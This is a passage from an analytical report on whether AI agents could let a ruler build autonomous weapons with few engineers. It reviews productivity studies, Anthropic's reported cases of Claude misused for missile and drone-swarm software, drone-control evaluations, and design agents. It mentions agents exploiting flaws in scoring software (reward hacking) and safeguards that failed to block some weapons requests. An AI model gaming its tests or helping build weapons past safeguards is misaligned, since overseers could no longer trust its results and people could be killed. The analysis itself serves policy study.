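The method has limits that matter for a weapon. It covers how an autopilot handles commands and missions, but not the low-level controllers that keep an aircraft steady, the software that reads the sensors, or physical interference such as false GPS signals. It also cannot find faults that appear only with particular hardware. There is no way to know how many faults it missed within the area it covers. In a separate trial, the agent that reads flight logs missed the fault in six of 25 logs known to contain one.

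The system also depends on a lot of human preparation. Liang and colleagues asked four models to find an example fault. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, found it in all three of its trials when given only the relevant code, but none of the models found it when given the complete source files. The researchers therefore built a program that picks out the relevant code for each command, which required people who knew how autopilots work.

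### More code is not more finished software

None of these experiments measured how many programmers an organisation could do without. The best evidence on that comes from ordinary software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

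The company reached that point in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that using AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. They also consider the company an unusually favourable setting because it paid for the tools without limits.

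By April 2026 the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, yet each developer produced at most about twice as much as before. AI's share of the code was therefore larger than its share of the work. If each programmer produces 1.46 times as much, the same job needs 68% of the programmers, and at 2.09 times, it needs 48%.

The invented staffing example assumed that agents would leave only 10 of the 100 person-years of software work. On He and colleagues' figures, they would leave between 48 and 68. The whole project would then take 110 to 130 person-years instead of 72, and finishing it in 18 months would take 73 to 87 people instead of 48. If each person has a 2% chance of refusing or disclosing, the chance that nobody does would be between 17% and 23%, instead of 38%.

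Much of the remaining work was review. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and does not show how easy the code will be to maintain.

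Public projects show a similar pattern. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review, and that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems flagged by automated code checkers remained in the latest version. When people do review AI-written code, they take somewhat longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code.

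The gain shrinks further between writing code and releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But releases rose by only about 30%, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works. Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review and 20% more releases for one generation of tools, conversational assistants. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

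They explain this by weak links, meaning human steps that hold up everything else. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where a value near zero means that one can hardly stand in for the other. The standard formula that economists use for this gives an idea of how strict 0.25 is. Let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of human work that the coding depends on, and give them equal weight:

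Y = (½C^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3

If C and H both start at 1, finished output Y is also 1. Raising C by 180% while H stays the same raises Y by only 24%, and even unlimited coding would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, and the closeness to the real 30% may be luck, but the formula shows how large gains in coding can coexist with small gains in releases.

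OpenAI similarly reported in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its own agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Whoever intervenes has to notice that something is going wrong and understand the work well enough to correct it, so on a weapons project that person would probably know they were helping to build a weapon.

The twentyfold saving in Burke's experiment means that AI did 95% of the work, while the figures from He and colleagues imply between 32% and 52%. Differences between the projects probably explain most of the gap. Burke wrote a small program from scratch, knew exactly what he wanted and had no colleagues to satisfy. The company had millions of lines of code, some of it from 2012, and hundreds of engineers who had to agree on changes. AI also helped more with newer code within the company, raising output by 44% in code collections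 started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

A replacement weapon would be a new project with no customers or old versions to support, so its software would probably resemble Burke's project more than the company's. Some of the weak links in commercial software would also disappear. But Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can clear such hold-ups as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, and much of the work of making a weapon reliable requires that knowledge.

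### Control, recognition and assurance

How much of the code agents can write depends on the type of software. Control software flies the vehicle, follows a route and carries out orders. The drone experiments deal almost entirely with this type, which suits agents well because a simulator can check most of the results. For a small drone that uses an existing autopilot, agents already seem close to being able to write the control software with one or two people supervising. A jet is harder, and no public experiment has had agents write anything comparable to the flight software of General Atomics' YFQ-42A.

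Target recognition is different because collecting suitable labelled examples usually takes far more effort than writing the training code. Faster programming would have done little to shorten the Replicator team's six months of data collection. Automatic checks are also weaker, because they can measure how often a model agrees with the labels but not whether the labelled pictures resemble what the weapon will encounter. Civilian work on drones that make their own decisions is still at an early stage. *AerialClaw* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which a language model interprets a mission and decides what a drone should do next, but demonstrates it only in simulation and leaves better perception and real flight to future work.

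Safety-critical assurance produces evidence about a program rather than the program itself. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that meets it, test rare conditions, and have people who did not write the code examine it. Agents can draft much of this material, but it is unclear whether anyone should trust it, especially if similar models wrote both the code and the tests, since they may overlook the same things. Burke calls testing AI-generated code an open problem that he did not solve, and Ramos Silva and Burke say the same of certifying a language model to command an aircraft.

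An illegitimate builder needs control software. Target recognition is partly optional, because a weapon that chooses its targets very crudely can still meet the definition of autonomous, though it would hit many of the wrong targets. Such a builder would be most likely to skip assurance. No regulator would require it, and skipping it removes the independent reviewers, who are among the people most likely to notice a missing authorization check. It also removes much of the human work that slowed the companies in the productivity studies, so those studies may understate how much agents would help a builder willing to use unreviewed code.

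The drawback is lower reliability, and it is unusually hard to make up for unreliable software by building more weapons. Suppose a ruler has 100 drones, and each has a separate 10% chance of a motor failure. About 90 will work, and the ruler can build a few extra to make up the difference. Now suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the control program contains a fault that appears only in real use. All 100 drones run the same program, so there is a 10% chance that they all fail together, and another 50 would fail with them. A cell with a single weapon faces the same 10% risk either way, but a ruler who has staked everything on one day has much more to fear from the shared fault.

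A faulty weapon can still do harm. A drone that acknowledges a command to pause but keeps flying is a nuisance during a survey, but an armed drone with the same fault could attack the ruler's own forces or people the ruler needs alive. Fault-finding agents like those of Liang and colleagues could recover some of the lost reliability without adding many people. But more than a quarter of the faults those agents reported were not real, and two experts had to separate the real faults from the false ones. A builder using this method would still need at least a few people who understand autopilots well to read the code closely.

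## Documented attempts to use AI in place of weapons engineers

Burke and the software companies had no reason to hide what they were doing, but people who build weapons usually do. Much of what is publicly known about their use of AI agents comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat intelligence report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. The report covers misuse of Claude models that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Conventional weapons development is one of its seven subjects, which also include hacking and fraud.

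Anthropic describes six weapons cases. In four, people used Claude to design a weapon or to write software for weapons or attack planning. In the other two, they used it to buy goods or gather intelligence. In the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators reconstructed such work from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic could read the requests, so it knows a lot about who wrote the software but much less about what happened away from the computer.

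### A missile cell in northern Yemen

A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. Anthropic did not name the group, but most press reports assume it was the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran that controls the area.

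The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "in place of human software engineers". Claude wrote the guidance, navigation and control software, which keeps a vehicle stable and on course, partly by adapting an open-source autopilot to the cell's hardware. The cell ran several instances of Claude at once. One wrote code, another reviewed that code and a third did research, while the humans assigned the tasks.

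Giving the review to an agent goes further than the software company that He and colleagues studied, and removes a person who might have realised what the program was for. It is unclear how well the agent did the review.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The cell eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the members were asking Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic's account does not establish whether the fault was in the software, the motor, the airframe or the way the parts fitted together. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon, but acknowledges that it could see only part of the programme.

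People still had to build that rocket, transport it and fire it before Claude could help explain the failure. A quick diagnosis may bring the next test forward, which slightly lowers the barrier of delay, but the launch still requires just as many people on site.

The two larger missiles are weaker evidence than the rocket. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* quotes Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, who thinks the Houthis may well be asking Claude about hypersonic missiles but are nowhere near having the production or technical capabilities to build them. They already have Iranian-made anti-ship missiles that can correct their course in flight, and he suspects they want to depend less on shipments from Iran. For the ballistic missile, the cell used Claude to run simulations meant to reduce the need for physical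 tests, according to Outlook India's *How A Yemen-Based Houthi Weapons Cell Used Claude To Develop Missile Software?*. Good simulations would not help much if the group could not make the missile.

The case also differs from the one the argument imagines, in which a ruler who distrusts his own engineers uses AI to build an autonomous weapon. A guided missile normally flies at a target that people chose before launch, so it need not be an autonomous weapon. And if the cell belonged to the Houthis, it was probably using Claude to fill a skill shortage, not to avoid engineers who might object. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) cites an estimate of 350,000 Houthi troops, but presumably few people in the movement can write guidance software.

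### An autonomous drone swarm

One of the Russian cases involved a weapon much closer to the kind discussed here. In mid-May 2026 a small team, probably freelancers, set out to build a swarm of attack drones. According to Anthropic, an AI model aboard each drone could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. On this description, a finished swarm would be an autonomous weapon. The team was designing a new weapon with no authorization check, rather than removing the check from an existing one.

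Claude Code wrote and tested the core software, which coordinated the drones, decided whether to attack, observe or return, and steered the final approach. The freelancers collected combat footage from Ukraine to train the target recognition, rented a computer for the training and set up the electronics. By using footage already online, they seem to have avoided the slow data collection that held up the Pentagon's Replicator team. Nobody outside the freelancers' group knows how reliable the result was.

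The team also loaded code onto real circuit boards and connected electronics to a simulator. Anthropic describes this as hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real electronics run the software while a simulator imitates their surroundings. This is a step towards integration, but an early and easy one, because electronics on a bench do not have to survive a flight. It is unknown whether the team ever flew a swarm or whether anyone used one in combat.

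The team took at most three and a half months to reach hardware-in-the-loop tests, since Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted by August. The members were specialists and may have started with their own code. How much time the agents saved is unknown because there is no estimate of how long the team would have needed without Claude.

The number of people involved is even less certain. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, but eight did only ordinary freelance work, so the weapons work seems to have gone through one account, which could have belonged to a single programmer or been shared by several people. The team also claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and two other state-backed bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. If the claim is true, officials outside the team also knew about the project, and a count of the programmers would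 not include them.

### Proposals, planning and purchasing

In the other four cases, AI did work that supports the building of a weapon. In China, a user whom Anthropic links to a defence manufacturer had Claude draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude also wrote parts of the control software and a plan for testing it. After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to criticise it as a hostile expert would. Another person would normally do this review, and might also raise concerns beyond the engineering.

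Another user in China, apparently a military researcher, had Claude build about 16 software modules for planning attacks on an opponent's radars and air defences. The software went through 12 versions, and partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A third user in China gathered public information about directed-energy weapons and their suppliers.

The second Russian case involved a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. Claude and browser agents found suppliers, compared prices and drafted tenders and letters. According to Anthropic, the tools completely automated work that would otherwise have taken a procurement clerk a lot of effort. Clerks see what a project is buying and can sometimes work out why, though they aren't usually discussed in arguments about weapons engineers.

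| Case | What people did | What the AI did | People known to have taken part | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided weapons, Yemen | Set the goals, assigned tasks, fired the rocket | Wrote and reviewed guidance software, ran simulations, helped diagnose the failure | A cell of unknown size | One rocket test, apparently a failure; no evidence of a fielded weapon | Account bans, though an offline simulation toolkit remained |
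| Drone swarm, Russia | Collected footage, set up the electronics, directed the work | Wrote and tested the core software | A small team of unknown size; one of nine accounts did weapons work | Hardware-in-the-loop tests; field use unknown | Account bans |
| Anti-torpedo system, China | Directed the drafts and sought a manufacturer's approval | Drafted and criticised documents, wrote some control software | One user identified | A proposal and parts of the software | Account ban |
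| Air-defence suppression software, China | Directed the design and chose the scenario | Built about 16 modules | One researcher identified | Twelfth version; operational use unknown | Account bans, though the researcher also had a self-hosted model |
| Procurement, Russia | Chose the goods and briefed a director | Found suppliers, compared prices, drafted tenders and letters | One manager, who reported to a director | Several purchases under way | Account ban |
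| Weapons intelligence, China | Chose the subjects and edited the results | Gathered public information, drafted briefings | One user, who claimed to lead a team of three | A 23-page report and other briefings | Account ban |

Anthropic says the users in the four development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Claude took over programming and paperwork for people who knew what they wanted to build. The cases give some support to the weak reading of the argument, in which fewer people do the work, but none comes close to the strong reading, in which no people build the weapon.

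### A surveillance system with one developer

None of the weapons cases has a reliable count of the people involved. A surveillance case elsewhere in Anthropic's report comes closer. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude as "the primary engineering workforce" for a national monitoring system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks.

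Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. The part of the system that writes an intelligence file on any phone number originally included a warrant requirement, but the operator had it removed. On a conventional project, several programmers would probably have seen that change, and any of them could have objected or told someone. Here, the developer may have been the only person outside the intelligence service who knew about it.

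This is close to what a ruler would need from the builders of a replacement weapon. If 30 engineers would otherwise have built the system, and each had a 2% chance of refusing or disclosing the work, the chance that none of them did would be 55%. With a single developer, it would be 98%. The 30 and the 2% are illustrative. The consultant may also have had help from people who never used Claude.

Software like this can go into service without a factory or a test range, so the case provides little evidence about the rest of a weapons project. But it suggests that an agent can remove a legal safeguard from a large government system without needing a team of programmers to agree. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the intelligence service had already deployed the system on its own computers with a local AI model.

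Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports a similar pattern in state surveillance, where individual officials and contractors have automated work that once needed teams. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target.

### Measuring the skill in simulation

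On the same day as the threat report, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities, published a set of evaluations titled *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The evaluations include three tasks in which a model writes software for a simulated small drone. In the first, the drone has to fly into a vehicle that someone has marked in the opening camera image. In the second, it has to find a target and drop a weight close to it. In the third, it has to follow a route while satellite navigation may fail or give false positions.

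Each model worked alone, with a written brief and basic programming tools but no internet access. It wrote the control code, ran a simulated flight, studied the resulting data and camera images, and revised the code. In most tests it had 12 flights to get the code working. The conditions changed slightly each time, so a model could not succeed by memorizing one flight.

Anthropic tested four of its own models and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. For the first two tasks, the table shows the percentage of flights that hit in the vehicle task and the percentage with a median miss of five metres or less in the drop task.

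| Task and conditions | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, parked and easy to see | 80% | 70% | 53% | 5% | 15% |
| Vehicle, moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Vehicle, average of all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Drop, stationary target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 92% | 83% |
| Drop, moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | Missed most | 53% |
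| Drop, weaving target in gusting wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

In the navigation task, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route when the satellite signal was good. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 finished within five metres of the destination on about a third of its flights, while Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 finished more than 100 metres away. All the models did badly when the position given by the signal drifted slowly away from the true one, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

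The stronger models can evidently write working control software for simple conditions, but their results get much worse as conditions become harder. In the vehicle task, however, Anthropic counted every flight, including the first attempts, so a score reflects how quickly a model learned as well as how good its final program was. Opus 5 did best partly because it made smaller changes to its code and wrote its own simulation of the drone to test the code before using a flight. A builder who could run thousands of simulated flights would have less need to limit how many they used.

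Anthropic regards the results as a minimum, because a real user could search the internet, reuse existing programs and correct the model's mistakes. That is reasonable for the software, but success in the simulator doesn't guarantee that a real drone would work. The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, and somebody else had chosen the vehicle to hit. Anthropic accepts that nothing can replace testing on real hardware, and expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

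None of the three tasks has a human baseline. An experienced engineer given the same 12 flights might have written a program that hit the moving vehicle 90% of the time or 20%, so Opus 5's 47% is hard to interpret. The post's main comparison with human performance concerns a different skill, working out where a photograph was taken. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres, against 151 for the best players of GeoGuessr, an online location-guessing game, but the players saw different images, so the comparison is loose. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not directly measure how much the models help people. The scores therefore cannot show how many engineers a model replaces, which the staffing argument depends on.

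Kimi K3's results matter for anyone who cannot rely on a provider's cooperation, because it is an open-weight model. It came fairly close to the leading models at dropping a weight on a stationary target but did far worse at hitting a vehicle. While the gap on harder tasks remains large, a builder limited to open-weight models would need more help from people. Anthropic expects these models to catch up and warns against treating the gap as a source of safety.

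### One company's account

The case reports and the evaluations both come from Anthropic and concern its own product. The company has reasons to exaggerate, because dangerous uses make its models look powerful and support the policies it wants. Its evaluation post, for example, ends by arguing that democracies should protect their advantage in chips. Anthropic also has reasons to play the cases down, since they show that its safeguards failed, and these opposing motives don't necessarily cancel out.

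Anthropic has published too little about the weapons cases for outsiders to check its account. Nobody outside the company can examine the code that Claude wrote for the Yemen cell, or judge how much of it the members had to fix. Outsiders complained of the same problem with Anthropic's November 2025 report that hackers had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, some researchers doubted that current agents could do this, and the lack of detail made the claims hard to evaluate.

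The cases are not a fair sample of such projects either. Anthropic can only report the users it catches, who may be less careful than the ones it misses. It also chose the most notable cases, which it says are not typical. Anthropic learned of the failed Yemen test because the users asked for help explaining the failure, and they would have had less reason to come back after a successful launch. The absence of any known working weapon is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

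Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told the Associated Press that it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think the movement would rely on open sources to develop its weapons. He would probably have denied it whether or not it was true, and his denial doesn't rule out a group working in Houthi territory.

Some independent experts have commented on other parts of the report. In CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, discussed a case in which someone linked to Iran used Claude to track American warships. She thought such users were doing what they already did, only faster and more efficiently. Her description fits the weapons cases quite well, although she was not talking about engineering.

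*Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, says Google also found that government-backed hackers used its Gemini models to research targets and develop malware. This makes it more believable that hostile groups use commercial AI for technical work, but it cannot confirm what happened in Yemen or Russia. A report from a second provider that its models were used for weapons software would help more than another case from Anthropic.

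### Was any of this new?

Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about the Yemen case in a blog post, *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026). He predicted more such cases because AI spreads expertise and capability to more people. One reader, Clive Robinson, commented that building a phone-based guidance system for a drone or rocket is "a 2nd year undergraduate 'group' project", that university rocket clubs already build their own control systems, and that open-source code makes AI unnecessary.

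Robinson was talking about a basic guidance system, the simplest part of the work, and he has a point about that. The Yemen cell started from an open-source autopilot, and students have built drone software without AI for years. But a 2,000-kilometre missile, or a swarm that chooses its own targets, is much harder to build than a student club's rocket.

The argument about replacing engineers also depends on whether the work now needs fewer people, not on whether it was possible before. Even Robinson describes a group project. Students had already built a control station similar to Burke's without AI, but they needed many times as many hours. Arab News' *Yemen's Houthis used Claude AI to build guided weapons* similarly reports that the Yemen cell's software would otherwise have required a team of engineers, but it doesn't give the size of that team.

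The reply is strongest for large projects. AI hardly changes the risk of exposure for a small cell. If each person has a 2% chance of refusing or disclosing, cutting a group of six to two raises the chance that nobody does from 89% to 96%. AI mainly helps such a cell by letting people who could not find a programmer start a project. It reduces the risk of exposure far more for a project of more than a hundred people, like the one in the invented staffing example, but neither the Yemen cell nor the Russian team appears to have been nearly that large.

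## Hardware design: vehicles, structures and electronics

The users in Anthropic's four development cases already had hardware and knew how to work with it, and they used Claude mostly for programming and paperwork. The third premise is that AI agents could also do the hardware engineering, which means designing the vehicle's structure, electronics and the rules that keep it under control.

Designing a part is harder to automate than writing a program, partly because each design choice affects others. Thickening a camera bracket makes it stronger but also heavier, changes how it vibrates and may leave no room for a screwdriver. Aluminium carries heat away better than plastic but costs more to shape. The designer also has to set tolerances, which are the small errors allowed in each dimension so that the parts still fit together.

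Hardware is also harder for an agent to check than software. An agent can test a program by running it, but it tests a bracket by running a computer model of it, and that test will miss any fault the model leaves out, such as a poor weld.

The difficulty also depends on how much of the design already exists. Adapting a known design means fitting it to different components or a different load. Optimising a design means changing its dimensions while keeping its layout. Creating a new architecture means deciding what the parts are and how they connect. Agents have become good at optimising, but they are still unreliable at creating anything complicated from scratch.

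### Improving a part by simulation

An engineering agent works much as a coding agent does. It proposes a design, runs a simulator, reads the result and revises. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example, in which the researchers had OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improve a stent, a metal mesh tube that a doctor expands with a balloon to hold a blood vessel open.

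An expanding stent stretches most at the bends in its mesh. The agent had to reduce the strain there without using more metal or making the open stent narrower. It worked on a computer-aided design (CAD) model with about 1,650 adjustable values. In each round it wrote up to three designs as short files of values, and ordinary software turned each file into a solid shape. The software then ran a finite element simulation, which divides a part into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. The agent received the strain at every bend and could study the full results with its own code before proposing the next designs.

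The agent had 15 simulations, including one of the original stent, and each took about two hours. Its best design reduced the strain measure by 32%. Tosca, an industrial shape-optimisation program, reduced it by 10% from the same starting design with the same number of simulations, although Starostina and colleagues say an expert might have achieved a larger reduction with different settings. The agent ran for 35 hours without human intervention and cost $19 in model fees.

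The agent evidently relied a lot on general engineering knowledge, because three quarters of the improvement came from the first round, when it had seen results only for the original stent. But it also used the simulation results. When the researchers replayed part of the run and swapped the strain figures between bends, the agent expected high strain at the bends that had been given high figures.

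Language models were worse at this in early 2025. Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, connected them to a simulator for hobby rockets. The leading models began with sound designs but struggled to use the simulation results to improve them, and levelled off below human performance. A much smaller model that Simonds trained on the task by trial and error outperformed both the leading models and human experts. That kind of training requires running the simulator a great many times, which would be difficult when each simulation takes two hours.

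The researchers also tested an earlier stent design by the agent in a more realistic simulation, which included squeezing the stent onto its balloon. The design's reduction in the strain measure fell from 25% to 14%. The most damaged spot had 63% less damage at full expansion, but the stent needed about 16% more force to squeeze, and some of its tips touched. The agent could not have learned about these side effects, because its own simulator covered only the expansion.

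Before the agent started, people also chose what to measure, set up the simulation and wrote the list of adjustable values. That list fixed the number of rings and bends, so the agent could optimise the stent but not propose a different kind. In a separate test, the researchers asked six models to set up the simulation of a simple bar themselves. Five usually produced a working study, but the weakest reported success on simulations that measured the wrong thing. A builder without a structural engineer might not notice that mistake.

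Open-weight models came fairly close to the best models on an easier problem, reshaping a hole in a plate to reduce peak stress. Tosca reduced the stress by 36% and Claude Fable 5.2 by 46–47%. Among the open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced it by 33–40% and Mistral Large 4 by 27–39%. This gap is much smaller than the one Anthropic found between its own models and Kimi K3 at steering a simulated drone into a vehicle. A builder refused by every provider could use an open-weight model for simple structural work without losing much.

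There is less evidence about airflow, which matters more for an aircraft than for a stent. According to Starostina and colleagues, agents can already set up and run flow simulations from a written description, and one system has optimised wing sections in slow, smooth flow. Real aircraft usually fly in turbulent air, which is much harder to simulate. In the earlier design studies that report the number, the model controlled between 2 and 25 values.

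### From a request to a working mechanism

*Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could design a mechanism from a plain request, rather than optimise one that already works. Its benchmark, FunCADBench, has 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, alarm clocks and coin sorters. For each one, the agent had to decide what parts were needed, draw them in CAD and make the assembly work in simulation. It had one attempt and three hours per mechanism.

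Together, four models solved 34 of the 46 tasks. Each solved most of the simple mechanisms, but the strongest, Claude Fable 5.1, solved only five of the 15 most complex. The models did worst when parts had to grip, slide against or lock into one another. Success also depended heavily on what the agent learned from testing, as the counts of working mechanisms for two of the models show.

| What the agent had | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
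|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| The requirements and a simulator | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
| Full tests that reported only a pass or a failure | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Full tests that described each failure | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |

When Astra had only a simulator, it tested an alarm clock's timekeeping and striker separately but never tried setting, triggering and stopping the alarm in sequence. One of the clock's wheels overlapped the alarm lever. The full tests caught a similar mistake in a gripper that Fable designed. The gripper could pick up an object once, but the object tipped over on release and the next grasp missed it. After Fable widened the pads and the support and reduced the force, the gripper worked twice in a row.

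The researchers had outlined these tests in advance, so they had worked out what each machine needed to do. For requests outside the benchmark, one agent proposes the outline and another checks it, but the results in the table do not cover such requests. If both agents overlooked something a new vehicle had to do, the tests would not check for it.

Zhang and colleagues also printed and assembled a few of the mechanisms in plastic, but they did not measure how often a design that passed in simulation worked once built. They warn that friction, small manufacturing errors and misalignment can make parts jam. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) claims that language models cannot write engineering drawings with the tolerances that industry needs. An agent can pass FunCADBench without anybody making the parts, so the benchmark does not show whether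 the agent's designs can be manufactured and would work once built.

### Circuit boards

To design a circuit board, an engineer draws a diagram of the circuit, places the components on the board and routes the copper traces that connect them. The traces must not run too close together, so each one leaves less room for the rest.

*PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates circuit-board routing. One part of the system plans the order and rough path of the connections. Another draws the traces with KiCad, a widely used design program, and reports any it cannot complete so that the planner can change the plan. On three sets of real boards, the system routed 94.9%, 100% and 40% without an error, while the best alternatives routed 81%, 64% and 30%.

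On the hardest set, the system completed an average of 94.9% of the connections, but the share of boards that passed was much lower because a single missing trace can make a board useless. *PCBWorld* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, calls large boards an open challenge. Even a board that passes may not work. On some finished boards, the system neglected pairs of traces that have to run together to carry one signal properly. The system also started with boards on which somebody else had already placed all the components.

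The company Quilter claims much more for its commercial tool, which handles placement as well as routing and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. One engineer used it to lay out a two-board Linux computer with 843 components, and Nijhawan (2026) reported in All About Circuits that it started on the first attempt. The trade magazine PCD&F reported that the tool did 98% of the placement, routing and physical checks in 27 hours. According to Quilter's *Project Speedrun*, the engineer then needed 38.5 hours to clean up the layout, compared with the 428 hours professional designers had quoted for the whole job.

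A computer that starts is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the figures come from the company that sells the tool, and the press accounts are based on its announcement. The 428 hours were quoted, not measured. The engineer also began with a finished circuit diagram, so the saving of about 91% applies only to laying out the circuit, not designing it. One designer working full time would have finished the 428 hours of work in about eleven weeks, so the tool reduced the delay far more than it reduced the number of people needed.

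In the hypothetical staffing example, AI reduces hardware design from 40 person-years to 16. If board layout made up 10 of the 40, it would fall to about one based on Quilter's figures. To reach 16, agents would still have to take over half of the other 30, which include structures, cooling and wiring.

### Chips

Chip designers describe a chip in a programming language, test the description in simulation and then turn it into a layout that a factory can use to make the chip. Much of this work is similar to writing software, which helps explain why agents have done well at it.

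*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt, by the company Verkor. Its agent turned a 219-word description into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The agent wrote its own tests, compared the processor's behaviour with a reference simulator and traced each difference to its cause. The design reached 1.48 gigahertz, short of the 1.6 Verkor had asked for, and was roughly as fast as a budget laptop processor from 2011. The layout was for a research model of a manufacturing process, not a real factory's process, so no factory could make the chip as designed.

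These are Verkor's claims about its own product, but the company also describes its weaknesses. The agent once reasoned that shorter code would give a faster chip, as if it were writing ordinary software. Verkor considers experienced human architects critical and, according to Tom's Hardware, estimates that a production-ready chip would still need five to ten experts. Verkor says a leading-edge chip now takes hundreds of engineers, but its own simple processor is far less complex than such a chip.

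Academic groups have had similar success with existing designs. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents improve an open-source processor that teams at Berkeley had developed over more than a decade. In less than a month, without human intervention, the agents made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs, though this increased the chip area by a third. The researchers checked the result by running more than 30 trillion instructions on a hardware simulator. But they had spent many months building the system that directed the agents, and they had to keep the scoring software out of the agents' reach, because agents will exploit flaws in a test to get a better score.

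In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents designed a processor and ran it on a reprogrammable chip. They did the detailed work, while a person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop. One person in that position would know far more about a project than any single member of a large team. Researchers have only begun to measure how well agents do another part of chip design, arranging the individual transistors of a custom circuit. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides 165 tasks for testing this.

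Someone building a drone would normally buy its chips, so building a replacement weapon doesn't require any of this. It matters because it shows that agents can manage long engineering projects when they have exact tests, though tests that good are rarely available for a wing or a cooling system.

### Control design

A controller turns measurements, such as an aircraft's tilt and speed, into commands to its motors or control surfaces. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a controller will behave well, which gives an agent a better check than simulation alone.

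Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, used this approach. Write the state of the vehicle as x and the commands as u. A simple controller is then

u = Kx

where K is a table of numbers that the designer has to choose. H-infinity methods look for a K that keeps the amplification of every possible disturbance below a limit, γ. In the researchers' system, one agent turns a request such as "settle within three seconds" into numbers. Another passes the problem to a conventional solver, which finds K and proves the limit. A third tests the controller from 50 random starting conditions. If it fails, a fourth agent adjusts the requirements, and the solver tries again. A fifth writes the final code.

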